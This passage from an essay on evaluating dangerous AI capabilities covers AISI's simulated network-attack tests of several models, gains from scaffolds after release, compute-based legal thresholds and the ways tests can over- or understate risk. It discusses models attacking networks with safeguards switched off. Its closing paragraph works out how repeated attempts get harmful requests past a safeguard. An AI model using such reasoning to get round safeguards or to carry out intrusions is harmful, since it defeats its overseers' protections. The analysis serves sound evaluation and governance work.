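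Partial progress can give a warning before the first complete success. On The Last Ones, an easier simulated attack with 32 steps, AISI gave several models ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It completed the attack in three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 steps, so counting only complete successes would have given it the same score as a model that completed no steps. A newer version of Mythos later finished six of ten runs, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With samples this small, the improvement from three to six could be due to chance.

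AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. In the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it warns that the results therefore do not show how the models perform with safeguards in place, as in public use.

### Abilities that grow after release

A developer tests a model before release, but users can keep improving the scaffold for as long as the model is available. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated the compute-equivalent gain of such improvements, which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same benefit. Most of the techniques they studied had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20.

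Several of these techniques select among a model's outputs. AlphaCode's methods for choosing programs gave a gain of about 6. A verifier that rated 100 candidate answers to each mathematics problem and submitted the best gave a gain of more than 26. Training that verifier took about 0.05% of the compute used to train the model, though producing each answer then took about 200 times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, and 0.05% of that is $25,000. Many people who could never train a leading model could afford such an improvement.

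These estimates are rough and now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' experiments, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. They also did not know how the gains would combine, or how larger models would change them. Newer models have learned some of the techniques, such as working through a problem step by step, in training.

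Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protections introduced before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. If a 50% success rate on some test would be dangerous and better scaffolds might add 20 percentage points within a year, the developer should act at 30%. That gain is hard to predict. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which at least shows the possible range.

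Falling prices can have a similar effect without any improvement in the scaffold. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token run on the institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $850, a tester could buy ten runs at the highest price or 714 at the lowest. If a model succeeded in 0.5% of runs, ten runs would give a 5% chance of at least one success and 714 would give 97%. The models are not equally capable, so switching to the cheapest might also lower the success rate, possibly to zero.

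A developer that hosts its own model can retest it when a better scaffold appears, and restrict access if necessary. It can also watch for accounts that make hundreds of suspicious attempts. It can do neither once people have downloaded the weights, so a decision to publish weights needs a larger buffer. Under METR's protocol, developers should also consider what further training others might give an open model.

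A legal threshold based on training compute can also exclude models that perform as well as those it covers. The EU's AI Act applies extra requirements to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that using ten times as much compute to answer a question can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much compute in training, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. By that estimate, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold, could perform like one trained with 1.2 to 4 × 10²⁵ operations if it used ten times as much compute to answer.

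Ord expects this to have mixed effects on misuse. Stealing a model becomes less attractive to someone who wants to run it on a large scale, because they still have to pay for the computing. But someone who needs only a few answers can spend heavily on each one, so more models become good enough for them. Ord also notes that extra computing helps most on tasks with objectively verifiable solutions, which are also the tasks where repeated attempts are easiest to exploit.

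Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different kind of limit, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, does not affect this loss. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models alike, and it would also miss any gain from a scaffold.

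In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think further training of existing pretrained models could plausibly produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a limit on pre-training perplexity because they expect it to slow progress and think developers could add other limits later.

### Can a test exaggerate the danger?

Strong elicitation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in practice. If a tester switches off the safeguards, removes the defenders, allows thousands of attempts and counts only the best, the result may describe a situation no attacker will be in. An exaggerated score can delay the release of a useful model or draw attention away from a more serious risk.

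Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that the Zero Energy result does not show that anyone with the public version of the model could break into a real company. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI has acknowledged similar limits in its earlier simulations, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

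Defenders could make a large difference to runs this long. If they had a 5% chance each hour of noticing and stopping the attack, a 15.4-hour run would escape detection 45% of the time and a 42.6-hour run 11% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, but in this hypothetical case the faster model would be about four times as likely to succeed.

Some safety decisions should still rest on tests without safeguards, which show what someone might do after getting around the safeguards or stealing the weights. Estimating the risk from ordinary public access requires a separate test with the safeguards on.

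METR's *Autonomy evals guide* also warns that testers will overestimate a model if they dismiss real failures as spurious. A tester who repairs every failure by hand may be measuring what the tester can do with the model's help. When a model crosses a threshold but the result could be a false alarm, the developer will often do better, according to METR's protocol, to pause and build a more thorough test than to pay immediately for expensive protections. But METR cautions that a developer under pressure might design the new test to get the answer it wants, and recommends scrutiny by independent experts.

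Ftrain quotes Anthropic on how test conditions differ from everyday use. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take people nearly five hours, but in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, 99.9% of the model's turns were shorter than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these numbers are not directly comparable, since METR's measures how long a task takes a person. Users also interrupt the model, and the model stops to ask questions. Short turns show how people usually work with Claude, so they offer little reassurance about an unusual user who leaves it running.

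The same test can also have elicitation that is too weak and conditions that are too easy. The Decoder reports that the institute had not tuned its tests for open models, and so may have slightly underestimated them, and that the simulated networks lacked real-world defences. These errors push scores in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Upper bounds are becoming harder to establish. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that developers justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some limit, which requires tests that the models fail. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the institute had expected it to last much longer. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported the same trend for abilities relevant to AI research, which are growing quickly and becoming more difficult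 to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026).

If no test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the decision to release it depends more on the safeguards, whose reliability also depends on the number of attempts. A safeguard that blocks 98% of harmful requests has a 98% chance of letting at least one through in 200 independent attempts. If each blocked request also has a 10% chance of leading to a permanent ban, the user's chance of ever getting one through drops to 17%.
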